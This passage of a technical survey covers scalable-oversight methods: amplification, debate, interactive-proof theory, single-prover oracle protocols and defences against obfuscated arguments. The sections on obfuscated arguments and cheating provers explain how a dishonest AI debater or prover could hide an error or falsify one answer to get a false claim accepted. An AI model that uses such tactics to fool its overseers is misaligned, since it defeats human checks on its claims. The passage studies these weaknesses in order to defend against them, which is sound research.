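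Leike and colleagues class recursive reward modelling as a kind of amplification that trains on rewards instead of imitation, so people only have to judge a result, not show how to reach it. Leike and colleagues expect that imitating an expert's reasoning would produce AI that is easier to understand and trust but might not be economically competitive.

People have to split the evaluation so that it covers everything that matters, because $A_k$ may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If no assistant compares the novel with existing books, for example, the agent may learn to copy one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation while another looks for omissions. As $k$ grows, people also do a smaller share of the evaluation and rely more on earlier agents. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes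 in the next. If developers could keep the errors within bounds, they could argue by induction that every agent is aligned, using each agent's reliability to support that of its successor.

### How errors spread through a tree of subclaims

Suppose a claim splits into three subclaims, each of those into three more, and so on for four levels, giving $3^4 = 81$ claims at the bottom. These claims, the leaves of the tree, are small enough for someone to judge directly with a 1% chance of error each. Suppose also that a claim holds only if all three of its subclaims hold, and that the errors are independent.

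Amplification builds the answer from the leaves upwards. The chance that all 81 judgements are right is

$$0.99^{81} \approx 0.44,$$

so there is a 56% chance of at least one mistake somewhere in the tree. A claim one level above the leaves rests on a mistake about 3% of the time. This rises to 9% at the next level and 24% at the one after, before reaching 56% at the top. The tree also has 40 places where someone combines three answers into one. If each of those steps goes wrong 1% of the time as well, the figure at the top is about 70%.

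Training doesn't require working through all 81 leaves for each question, because $X$ has already learned to answer the questions one level down. But any mistakes it learned there carry over into the next round. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this in a toy task, where a model has to find where an item ends up after the same rearrangement is repeated many times. To answer for 32 repeats, the system asks where the item is after 16, then where it ends up after 16 more. Both replies have to be right, and accuracy was slightly lower at each further level of splitting.

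In the version of debate that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) starts from, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and gives her answer to each. Bob picks one to dispute, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they reach a single leaf, which the judge checks. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one of her subclaims must be false at every level, and Bob can follow the false ones down. If her claim is true, she can give true subclaims at every level, and any leaf Bob picks will be true. Either way, the judge has to get only one leaf right, and fails 1% of the time. If the judge also checks at each of the four levels that the three subclaims would establish the claim, those four extra judgements raise the chance of an error to about 5%.

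These figures for debate depend on strong assumptions. Bob has to be able to find the false subclaim, and a dishonest Alice may be able to hide it from him. The judge's mistakes also have to be unpredictable. If the judge always misjudges certain leaves, perhaps because of a prejudice, and Bob knows which ones, he can steer the debate to such a leaf whenever Alice's tree has one, even if she is honest. The chance that her tree has one is 56%, so Bob's knowledge of the judge can remove debate's whole advantage over amplification.

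The figures for amplification are close to a worst case, because the example needs every leaf to be right. If any two of the three subclaims are enough to settle a claim, one wrong leaf does not make the answer wrong, and the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03% after a single level. This requires the errors to be independent, which is doubtful when the same model answers every question. Christiano and colleagues also had their system return a question mark whenever the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, which stops some mistakes from being passed up the tree. Errors in numerical estimates may partly cancel out or may all be in the same direction. If each of the three pineapple figures is 10% too high, the final estimate is 33% too high.

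The holiday question shows another difference. Suppose there are 81 destinations and the person can compare three at a time. Amplification needs 40 comparisons in four levels. The best destination appears in only four of them and comes out on top about 96% of the time. A debate can end after two statements, since Alice names a place and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Irving and colleagues conclude from this kind of case that debate can still work when finding the right subquestion is too hard for any person, because a debater finds it. In amplification, the person, or a model trained to imitate her, has to think of it.

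### The bank's memo in a debate and in amplification

A manager at the bank uses a debate to decide whether to replace the old sorting program. Alice says the bank should switch. She claims that failures of the old program cost £300,000 last year, that the change would cost £100,000, and that the disruption would be minor. Bob says the bank should wait. He disputes the first figure, because most of those failures came from a data feed that the bank has since replaced. Alice answers that the new feed has already caused the same failure twice, and shows two entries in the log. The manager reads the two entries, confirms that they describe the same failure, and decides in Alice's favour.

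The manager has not checked the cost of the change or read the rest of the log. She takes Bob's failure to dispute the cost as evidence that he couldn't, which is reasonable only if he would have been able to find any mistake there and wanted to win. Alice's summary also helped by putting most of the case into pounds, so that Bob could attack one figure in a sum. Irving and colleagues say this method works when the considerations combine through a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general. If Bob had argued that even a small chance of paying salaries late was unacceptable, the debate would have ended on a question about what the bank is willing to risk, which the manager would have had to answer herself.

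Christiano and colleagues illustrate amplification with a person comparing two designs for a public transport system. The person asks how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong, and splits each question into smaller ones. The manager could similarly ask what the old program's failures cost, what the change would cost, and what could go wrong during it. To answer the second question, she might ask about staff time, testing, and similar projects at other banks. Separate copies of the AI answer, and she combines the answers and decides how much disruption is acceptable. She gets some information about every part of the decision, including matters that neither debater would have raised. But a wrong figure for staff time goes into the total without anyone disputing it.

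Suppose the memo's author ran forty speed tests and reported only the three that the new routine won. In a debate, Bob has a reason to look for the other 37 and can show the manager the test records. In amplification, the manager asks whether the new routine is faster, and a copy that sees only the memo correctly reports that it won all three tests. She learns of the omission only if she thinks to ask how many tests there were, because each copy learns only to answer the question it receives. Irving and colleagues suggest bringing the two schemes closer by training the AI that asks the subquestions as an opponent of the AI that answers them. The AI asking the questions would then be rewarded for exposing inconsistencies, so it would have a reason to ask about the missing tests.

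## What do debate and proof checking share in the theory of interactive proofs?

The kernel that checks a formal proof and the judge of a debate are both weak verifiers checking a stronger prover. Complexity theorists have studied this situation since the 1980s as interactive proofs, and their theorems establish which questions each kind of check can settle in principle. Some of these theorems fail once an answer depends on a person's judgement, which is the main theoretical argument for using two competing AIs instead of one, although in 2026 researchers found cases where one is enough.

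### Written proofs

In the simplest arrangement, the prover sends one written proof and the verifier reads it without asking anything. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way. A fast verifier $V$ accepts $(q, w)$ for some proof $w$ if the answer to question $q$ is yes, and for no $w$ if the answer is no. The length of $w$ may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of $q$.

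A formal proof fits this pattern, with the statement as $q$, the proof as $w$ and the kernel as $V$. Soundness here doesn't depend on chance.

Proof checking fits the pattern only if the length of the proof is limited. "This statement has a proof of at most a million steps" is an NP claim, as long as the million counts towards the size of the question. Without a limit, a one-line statement may have only enormously long proofs, and the kernel still has to read every step. A computer can read millions of steps, but a person checking the proof would stop after a few pages. A verifier that can ask questions may not have to read the whole proof.

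### Adding questions and randomness

In an interactive proof, the verifier and the prover exchange messages, and the verifier can toss coins that the prover can't predict. The exchange must be complete, and sound with high probability against any prover, however powerful.

Suppose a taster claims that two brands of cola taste different, and her friend can't tell them apart. He tosses a coin out of her sight to decide which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. If she is bluffing, she has a one-in-two chance of being right each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. If she does get twenty in a row right, he is convinced that the colas taste different, even though he still can't taste the difference himself.

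Without randomness, an interactive proof can settle only problems in NP. The prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, and the verifier could check it like any written proof.

With randomness, a single prover can do much more. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory (growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), however long it takes. For example, counting to $2^{100}$ would take a fast computer far longer than the age of the universe, but needs only about 100 binary digits of memory. PSPACE contains NP, because a program can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger, although nobody has proved that it is larger at all. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, meaning that the problems with interactive proofs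 (the class IP) are exactly those in PSPACE.

### The sum-check protocol

The main tool in the proof of IP = PSPACE is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a total without adding it up. For example, the claim might be that "$x$ OR $y$" is true for three of the four ways of setting $x$ and $y$ to 0 or 1. This example is small enough to check by hand, but the protocol works the same way when there are too many cases to list.

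The prover and verifier start by turning the logic into arithmetic. The expression $x + y - xy$ equals 0 when both variables are 0 and equals 1 in the other three cases, so the claim becomes

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}} \; \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} (x + y - xy) = 3.$$

They work modulo 97, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 97. The expression now also has a value at points such as $x = 5$, which mean nothing as logic. An honest run goes like this:

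1. The prover adds up the expression over both values of $y$, leaving $x$ open as $X$. This gives $X + (X + 1 - X) = X + 1$, which it sends. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and computes $5 + 1 = 6$. The prover now has to show that the expression with $x = 5$ adds up to 6 over the two values of $y$.
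3. The prover puts 5 into the expression and leaves $y$ open as $Y$. This gives $5 + Y - 5Y = 5 - 4Y$, which it sends. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 1, and confirms that they add up to 6.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and computes $5 - 28 = -23$, which is 74 modulo 97. It then evaluates the original expression once, at the point $(5, 7)$, and gets $5 + 7 - 35 = -23$. The two values agree, so it accepts.

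Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4. Its first message has to be a straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it can't send $X + 1$. Suppose it sends $2X + 1$ instead. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at $X = 0$. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can answer honestly from there and be accepted, because everything it still has to show is true. If the verifier picks 5, the prover's line gives 11 where the true value is 6, so the prover has to defend another false total. It might send $5 + Y$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. If the verifier then picks 7, this line gives 12 but the expression gives 74, so the verifier rejects.

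Whatever lines the prover chooses, it has at most one chance in 97 of escaping detection in each of the two rounds, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $2/97$, or about 2%. In general, with $n$ variables, each raised to at most the power $d$, and a prime $p$ in place of 97, the bound is $nd/p$, which is negligible when $p$ is large. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ cases, but the protocol takes 100 rounds and one evaluation of the expression. Shamir's proof extends the method from totals to claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every", and adds steps that keep the powers from growing.

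The values of the first message at 0 and 1 are the subtotals for the two halves of the table of cases. If the verifier used only these subtotals, without the extra points, it would pick a half at random and repeat until it reached a single case. A prover claiming a total of 4 could then confine its lie to one case, such as 0 OR 0, and the verifier would find it one time in four. With 100 variables, it would almost never find it. Polynomials help because a lie about one case changes the value at almost every point outside the table.

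### Why this fails for human judgement

Suppose the bank's manager is choosing between four plans for changing its sorting program. The change can happen in payroll week ($x = 1$) or not ($x = 0$), and the old program can stay on as a backup ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$). Let $J(x, y)$ be 1 if she would accept the plan and 0 if she wouldn't. An AI claims that she would accept three of the four. The sum-check protocol would run as before until the last step, where somebody has to supply $J(5, 7)$. The manager can judge a plan when $x$ and $y are each 0 or 1, but $x = 5$ and $y = 7$ don't describe a plan.

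Mathematicians can define a value for $J(5, 7)$. Exactly one expression without squares or higher powers of $x$ or $y$ agrees with her four answers, and at $(5, 7)$ it equals

$$24\,J(0,0) - 30\,J(1,0) - 28\,J(0,1) + 35\,J(1,1).$$

With the values of "$x$ OR $y$" this gives $-23$, as before. But working it out takes all four of her answers, which the protocol was meant to avoid collecting. If plans had 100 yes-or-no features, she would have to answer about $10^{30}$ questions. The verifier can't let the AI supply the value either, because the verifier uses it to check the AI.

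Theorists represent the manager as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A database or a laboratory test can be an oracle too. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party may consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because no suitable protocol exists for some oracles. Suppose an oracle holds $2^{100}$ random yes-or-no answers, and the claim is that the number of yeses is odd. A program with little memory can check this by going through the answers one at a time. Now suppose the claim is true and one prover can convince a verifier who looks up a million answers. There must be some answer that the verifier almost never looks up. If that answer changes, the claim becomes false, but a dishonest prover can behave exactly as if nothing had changed, and the verifier will almost certainly accept.

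According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a sensible rule of thumb when the question depends partly on people's judgement. It matters less for the bank's sorting routine, which has a complete mathematical description. Relativising is also not enough, because a theorem can hold relative to every oracle and still assume that the provers can do things no real AI could do.

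### Debate as a game of alternating choices

Irving and colleagues connect debate to complexity theory by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that returns true or false. Alone, $H$ can settle only problems in P, the class that fast programs can solve. If Alice may make one statement $x$, which $H$ then checks, debate reaches NP. If Bob may reply with $y$, Alice is right about question $q$ when there is an $x$ such that $H(q, x, y)$ is true for every $y$. This two-turn debate is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow as any fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, where people supply the answers, and NP to reinforcement learning, where people only judge them.

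The proof is short because a standard theorem does most of the work. A program can quickly rewrite any PSPACE question in the form

$$\exists x_0\, \forall y_0\, \exists x_1\, \forall y_1 \cdots\; \varphi(x_0, y_0, x_1, y_1, \ldots),$$

where $\exists$ means "there is", $\forall$ means "for every", every variable is 0 or 1, and $\varphi$ is quick to evaluate. Alice chooses the $x$'s, Bob chooses the $y$'s, and they take turns. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. For example, "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $x$ OR $y$" is true, and Alice wins by choosing 1. "There is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $x$ equals $y$" is false, and Bob wins by choosing the opposite of whatever Alice chose. The judge only has to put the chosen values into $\varphi$ once. In the other direction, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program can search every possible debate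 of limited length one line at a time.

This argument relativises, so it still holds if $\varphi$ includes questions for the manager. The judge asks her only about plans that could exist, because the players choose only 0s and 1s.

Debate can also check the total from the sum-check example. Suppose Alice claims that "$x$ OR $y$" is true in all four cases. Bob disputes the half with $x = 0$. Alice says that the formula is true in both cases in that half, and Bob disputes the case where both variables are 0. The judge evaluates 0 OR 0 and Alice loses. If the table held the manager's answers, the judge would ask the manager about this one plan. Bob's choices, like the random points in sum-check, lead the verifier to a point where it can detect the lie.

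Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below $2^n$. Alice states the total and the subtotal for the lower half, Bob says which half is wrong, and after $n$ halvings the judge tests whether a single number is prime. They treat a long simulation similarly. Alice gives the state at the midpoint and at the end, and Bob picks the half he disputes, so about 20 halvings reduce a million steps to one. This version works only when each step has exactly one possible outcome.

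All of this assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect anyone to train models that can solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict what people can learn from the AIs.

### Harder questions

Two larger classes show the same pattern. NEXP contains claims whose written proofs may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. RE contains every claim that some program would eventually confirm, with no limit on time. Examples are "this program stops" and "this statement has a formal proof of some length".

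| Class | What is enough if the question is fully mathematical | What is enough if everyone may also consult an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but can't communicate | Two competing provers, with the judge and each prover able to question copies of the provers |
| RE | Two provers who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to places in a memory of unlimited size |

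The methods in the middle column encode the question in polynomials, so they fail when the computation queries an oracle, for the same reason that sum-check does. Two isolated provers cannot communicate during questioning, but they can try to coordinate their answers beforehand. Using competing provers avoids the polynomials but requires the much stronger assumption that the provers are true opponents and both play perfectly.

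For NEXP, the remedy is cross-examination. The copies of Alice don't see one another's answers, so the answers have to be consistent, as if she had written out her whole proof in advance. Bob looks for two answers that conflict and shows the judge only those. For RE, the debaters refer to places in a table of any size, move from one place to the next in a way that both can check, and never read a full address to the judge. This method is of purely theoretical interest, because no real computer has unlimited memory.

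Amplification belongs with debate in the PSPACE row. Irving and colleagues list recursion over an exponentially large tree of limited depth among the problems in PSPACE, and the ideal tree of people consulting copies of themselves is such a recursion. Conversely, such a tree could settle any PSPACE question. Given a formula that begins "there is an $x$", the person asks one copy about $x = 0$ and another about $x = 1$, and says yes if either copy does. For "every $y$", she says yes only if both do. The copies at the bottom evaluate $\varphi$ and can ask the manager about possible plans, so this argument relativises too. But every copy must answer correctly, so amplification's place in the table describes what a perfect tree could compute and gives the person no protection against a dishonest copy.

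### Returning to a single prover

Debate needs two equally capable AIs, trained so that they really compete, with one of them telling the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that this may be unrealistic and ask when one AI is enough. They consider problems that are small by the standards of PSPACE, where the AI can run the whole procedure in a feasible time. They aim for a verifier that does much less work and makes far fewer oracle queries than the procedure.

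Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that, for some procedures, a verifier that consults the oracle much less often than the procedure does will accept some false claims. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) report in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* that this remains true even when the verifier can question the prover, and even when it only has to withstand provers with realistic computing power. A cheating prover can follow the procedure faithfully except for one false oracle answer, which nobody can detect without checking that answer. Suppose an AI claims that none of 10,000 payments broke the bank's rules, but one did. A manager who checks 100 payments at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

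*How to Avoid Debate* gets around this by restricting either the procedure or the oracle. The restriction on the procedure is that it must be robust. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the bank has a written procedure that puts 10,000 questions about old failures to an expert and works out from her answers whether the data feed was mainly to blame. Suppose also that the result would change only if more than 1% of the answers were wrong, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The cheapest protocol then works like this:

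1. The AI carries out the procedure and records all 10,000 questions and answers. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, from which it can later reveal any single entry. With realistic computing power it can't find a different entry that would also match the fingerprint.
2. The AI uses a cryptographic method, due to Joe Kilian, to convince the verifier that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the procedure, given the answers on that list, produces the claimed result. This takes little communication, and the verifier doesn't repeat the procedure.
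3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon = 200$ entries at random, and the AI reveals them. The verifier puts the 200 questions to the expert and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claimed result is false, more than 1% of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that 200 random entries miss all of them is at most $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. The formal theorem allows for other ways to cheat and guarantees only that a false claim is accepted at most half the time. Twenty repetitions would bring this below one in a million and require 4,000 questions. The number of human answers grows as $1/\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor, and does not depend on the length of the procedure, so 200 questions would also be enough for a procedure that asks ten million.

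*How to Avoid Debate* also gives a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but its verifier needs more human answers and more computing time. If the procedure asks follow-up questions in $d$ rounds, with each round depending on earlier answers, the verifier needs roughly $d/\varepsilon$ human answers. Follow-up questions also let a dishonest prover see which later entries the verifier wants before choosing small errors to make in early answers. The protocol prevents this by making the prover send a checksum, a short summary that identifies the exact answers, for every round at the start.

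### When is a procedure robust?

Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness natural for human judgement because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on one answer isn't worth much anyway. They suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people, could make many tasks robust.

Redundancy helps with people's random mistakes, but it does little against a prover that puts all its lies in one place. If the procedure asks five people about each of the 10,000 payments, one of which broke the rules, it has 50,000 answers, and a prover can reverse the conclusion by falsifying three of them, all about the bad payment. That is 0.006% of the answers, a smaller share than the 0.01% it had to falsify when one person judged each payment, so the verifier would still need tens of thousands of checks. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to turn the intuition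 about redundancy into a theorem. The impossibility result limits what such a theorem could cover, since some questions depend on a single fact.

At the other extreme, a simple poll is robust but doesn't need an AI prover. A manager can check the claim that most of 10,000 customer letters are complaints by reading a few hundred chosen at random. The protocol is most useful for a long procedure in which the right questions become clear only along the way, so the manager can't draw the sample herself.

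The honest AI also has to know what the expert would say, because the theorem assumes that both sides can consult the same oracle. If the AI asks her all 10,000 questions, the protocol saves her no work. If it predicts her answers and is right 99.5% of the time, its error rate is within the 1% tolerance, but it passes all 200 checks only about 37% of the time. A verifier could take a larger sample and allow a few mismatches, but the published protocol rejects at the first mismatch.

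### Low-degree oracles

The other restriction is that the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree over a finite field (a number system like the remainders modulo 97). The oracle then has answers at points like 5, which restores what sum-check needed. The procedure no longer has to be robust. The prover commits to a polynomial $G$ that encodes all the questions and a polynomial $F$ that encodes all the answers. It uses Kilian's method again to show that the procedure gives the claimed result with these answers. The verifier then picks a random point $u$, learns $G(u)$ and $F(u)$, and asks the oracle a single question to check that $F(u) = O(G(u))$, where $O$ is the oracle. If $F$ is wrong anywhere, it is wrong at almost every point, so one question is nearly always enough.

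That one question will almost certainly be at a point that means nothing to a person, so the protocol doesn't apply directly to human judgement. It suits databases better, because any table of data extends to a low-degree polynomial, as the manager's four answers did above. But somebody trustworthy has to hold the whole table and calculate values at the requested points. Chen, Kalai and Xi see the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. A person's judgement might be such an oracle, if a model could imitate it well enough.

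The two restrictions have different costs:

| | Robust procedure | Low-degree oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle questions by the verifier | About $1/\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor | One |
| What the oracle must answer | Ordinary questions from the procedure | A question at a random point of the field |
| Main assumption | A small share of wrong answers never changes the result | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial |
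| Cryptographic assumption in the cheapest version | Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint | A certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is hard |

In both cases the verifier must have an exact description of the procedure and lack only the ability to carry it out. The bank has no such description for its memo. Chen, Kalai and Xi list tasks without an exact description as an open problem. They also haven't tested their protocols in experiments, so nobody knows which real oversight tasks are robust enough for them.

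### Proofs that other people can check

These protocols convince only the verifier that runs them, because the prover must not know the verifier's random choices in advance. Goldwasser and Kalai show that, for robust procedures that need limited memory, the AI can instead produce one short certificate and update it as it works. This would suit an assistant that continues a task over many conversations. The verifier needs about $\lambda/\varepsilon$ oracle questions, where $\lambda$ sets the level of security, and a secret key that hides which answers it will check.

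They also prove that some secrecy or fresh randomness is necessary. For example, suppose a procedure looks up 1,000 yes-or-no entries and reports the majority, and a verifier follows a public rule to read 50 of them. If those 50 are yes and the other 950 are no, the verifier sees the same thing it would see if every entry were yes, so it accepts a false majority. This happens even though the claim is highly robust, meaning that a prover has to misreport hundreds of entries to support it. In the full proof, the oracle is fixed first, and the cheating prover then chooses a question whose entries follow this pattern. The result covers verifiers that toss no coins of their own and rely on short public settings.

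Digital signatures remove the need for both secrecy and robustness. If the expert signs each question together with her answer, the AI can prove that it used only signed answers. Anyone with her public key can then check the certificate without asking her anything, even if a single answer decides the result. Signing saves work for auditors and later users, but not for the expert, who still has to answer and sign every question in the procedure.

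Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe the ways around the impossibility result as a choice of what to trust. Debate needs an honest opponent, the method of Chen, Kalai and Xi needs a robust procedure, and signatures need a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the key safe. They then ask whether a verifier can check a claim without learning the confidential data behind it. For example, a company might want to prove that a secret molecule passes laboratory tests without revealing the molecule.

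In general, a prover cannot prove such a claim and keep the underlying data secret, even if the verifier may spend far more time than the original calculation took. For example, a table might have a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test, with random results, and the prover might claim that some row shows a pass in every column. If the verifier never looked at the winning row, a cheating prover could pick any row, pretend that it showed only passes, and be believed. So the verifier has to look at that row, which reveals the molecule. The result extends to debate. However, if the laboratory signs its results, the prover can prove the claim and keep the molecule secret.

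### Models that prove their own answers

If a question has a complete mathematical description, an AI developer can use interactive proofs without an oracle. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. For example, a model might output 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, then prove it by showing that 6 divides both numbers and that $3 \times 30 - 84 = 6$. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide $3 \times 30 - 84$, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier can check this with a little arithmetic, without searching for divisors.

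*How to Avoid Debate* notes that these models keep the usual soundness guarantee and relax completeness. Any prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a wrong answer, but the model only has to produce convincing proofs for most of the questions it is likely to get. Like proof-gated acceptance, this could work for the bank's sorting routine but not for the memo.

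## Can a dishonest AI win a debate by hiding its error?

In theory, a dishonest debater loses when both sides play perfectly. But real debaters have limited computing power, and one may know that the other's argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often exploit this. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains an error that nobody in the debate can feasibly locate.

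### An error that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number $N$ is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test which shows that $N$ has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Exactly one of the two primes is smaller than $\sqrt{N}$. Alice divides the numbers up to $\sqrt{N}$ into a lower and an upper range and says that neither contains a factor. This is false for one of the ranges, and Bob has to choose which to dispute. If Alice picked the dividing point well, he can only guess. She then splits the range he chose, and the process repeats. After 20 splits, Bob's range still contains the factor in only about one debate in a million. In the others, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins.

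Bob could instead prove that his test is reliable and show its result. Alice can reply that some step of his argument must be wrong because her own argument is good, though she doesn't know which step, and Bob can say no more than that about her argument.

Barnes and Christiano offer the prime number only as a simplified illustration, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that pattern. They were more worried about ordinary language, where they found a recipe for building such arguments. Suppose the bank's change of sorting program will not be finished by December, and Alice says that it will. She picks a related claim that is about 50% likely and argues as follows:

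1. The data team will be free in October.
2. If the data team is free in October, the change will be finished by December.

If the team is busy, statement 1 is false. If the team is free, statement 2 is false, because the change will be late anyway. So exactly one is false, and Bob doesn't know which. Alice defends each statement in the same way, with another claim that is about 50% likely, and exactly one of the resulting four statements is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims with a single error among them, and Bob thinks each one is almost certainly true.

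Honest arguments can look much the same. An expert may trust a conclusion because of long experience, but to convince a layperson she has to spell out many small steps that she never went through herself. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, one honest argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to favour the honest side. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, and to the judge this looks the same as Bob truthfully saying it about Alice's argument. Bob's failure to find a flaw is evidence only if the judge knows that he would have found one if there were one. The bank's manager relied on Bob's ability to find flaws when she accepted a cost that he had not disputed.

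Amplification has a similar weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the AI can't answer, and nobody can tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without checking all of it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely only on arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument is either short enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. Later replies to the problem have taken one of these two routes.

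### Why the trick fails against a proof checker

The kernel checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to know where to look for an error. Alice could not prove her false claim about $N$, however finely she split the range. She would need a proof for each part, and a consistent theory has no proof for the part that contains a factor. An obfuscated argument depends on claims that nobody has supported yet, and a complete formal proof has no such claims. A dishonest debater benefits from making an argument longer, but making a formal proof longer only adds to the machine time needed to check it.

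The prover now has to find and write the whole proof. An honest AI may fail, and people then can't tell whether it couldn't produce a proof or withheld one. The kernel also can't check the bank's memo, because the memo has no specification. Debate therefore needs its own way to deal with hidden errors.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, comes closest to a formal proof. Alice writes out her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it all and names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice cannot hide an error, because Bob can find it with about as much work as she spent writing the argument. If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest debater needs roughly $T \log T$ computing time, while the number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows.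 The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

That result assumes that people always answer a question the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where people's answers vary at random, using the example of an AI that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She has to state how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw exists, say three in four. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters and rules for Alice if close to three quarters of them agree.

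Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so this version needs another condition. If every probability of a human answer shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result must shift by at most $K\delta$, for some fixed $K$. The number of judgements grows as $K^2$. In the worst case $K$ is about as large as $T$, and the protocol saves work only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. Even with $K = 1$, the protocol as printed takes about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. Its constants are this large because it was designed to prove that the number of answers doesn't depend on $T$.

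The main drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of software, where the AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The protocol can't help when the full argument is too long to write. Recursive debate, which follows a single path through the tree, looked most promising in those cases.

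### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, keeps the single path but no longer asks Bob to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
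3. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the claim they have just split. If it differs from the one he gave before, Alice can win the difference by saying in advance whether his earlier figure was too high or too low. If she names the wrong direction, she loses it.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
5. At the bottom, a person judges the claim, and Alice wins or loses the difference between that verdict and Bob's probability in the same way.

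Suppose Alice divides the range of possible factors of $N$ into ten parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one part contains a factor but not which, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. Alice may pick a claim and bet that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she breaks even. She could profit only if she knew better than Bob where the factor was.

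But a dishonest Bob can say the same thing about a true claim. Suppose Alice's claim needs ten statements to be true, and all of them are. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only 0.1 off on any statement Alice can pick, so her reward is a tenth of what it would be for his full error. If he does this again at the next level, her reward falls to a hundredth. The protocol raises the stakes at every level to compensate, but it can only do so to a fixed extent.

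Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument step is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrongly assessed, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A claim that needs all of its ten subclaims has $\rho = 10$, while a claim supported by many overlapping pieces of evidence can have a much smaller $\rho$. An honest Alice whose arguments are stable and who can answer every subclaim earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, where $d$ is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. This second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument leads the protocol to reject true claims but not to accept false ones.

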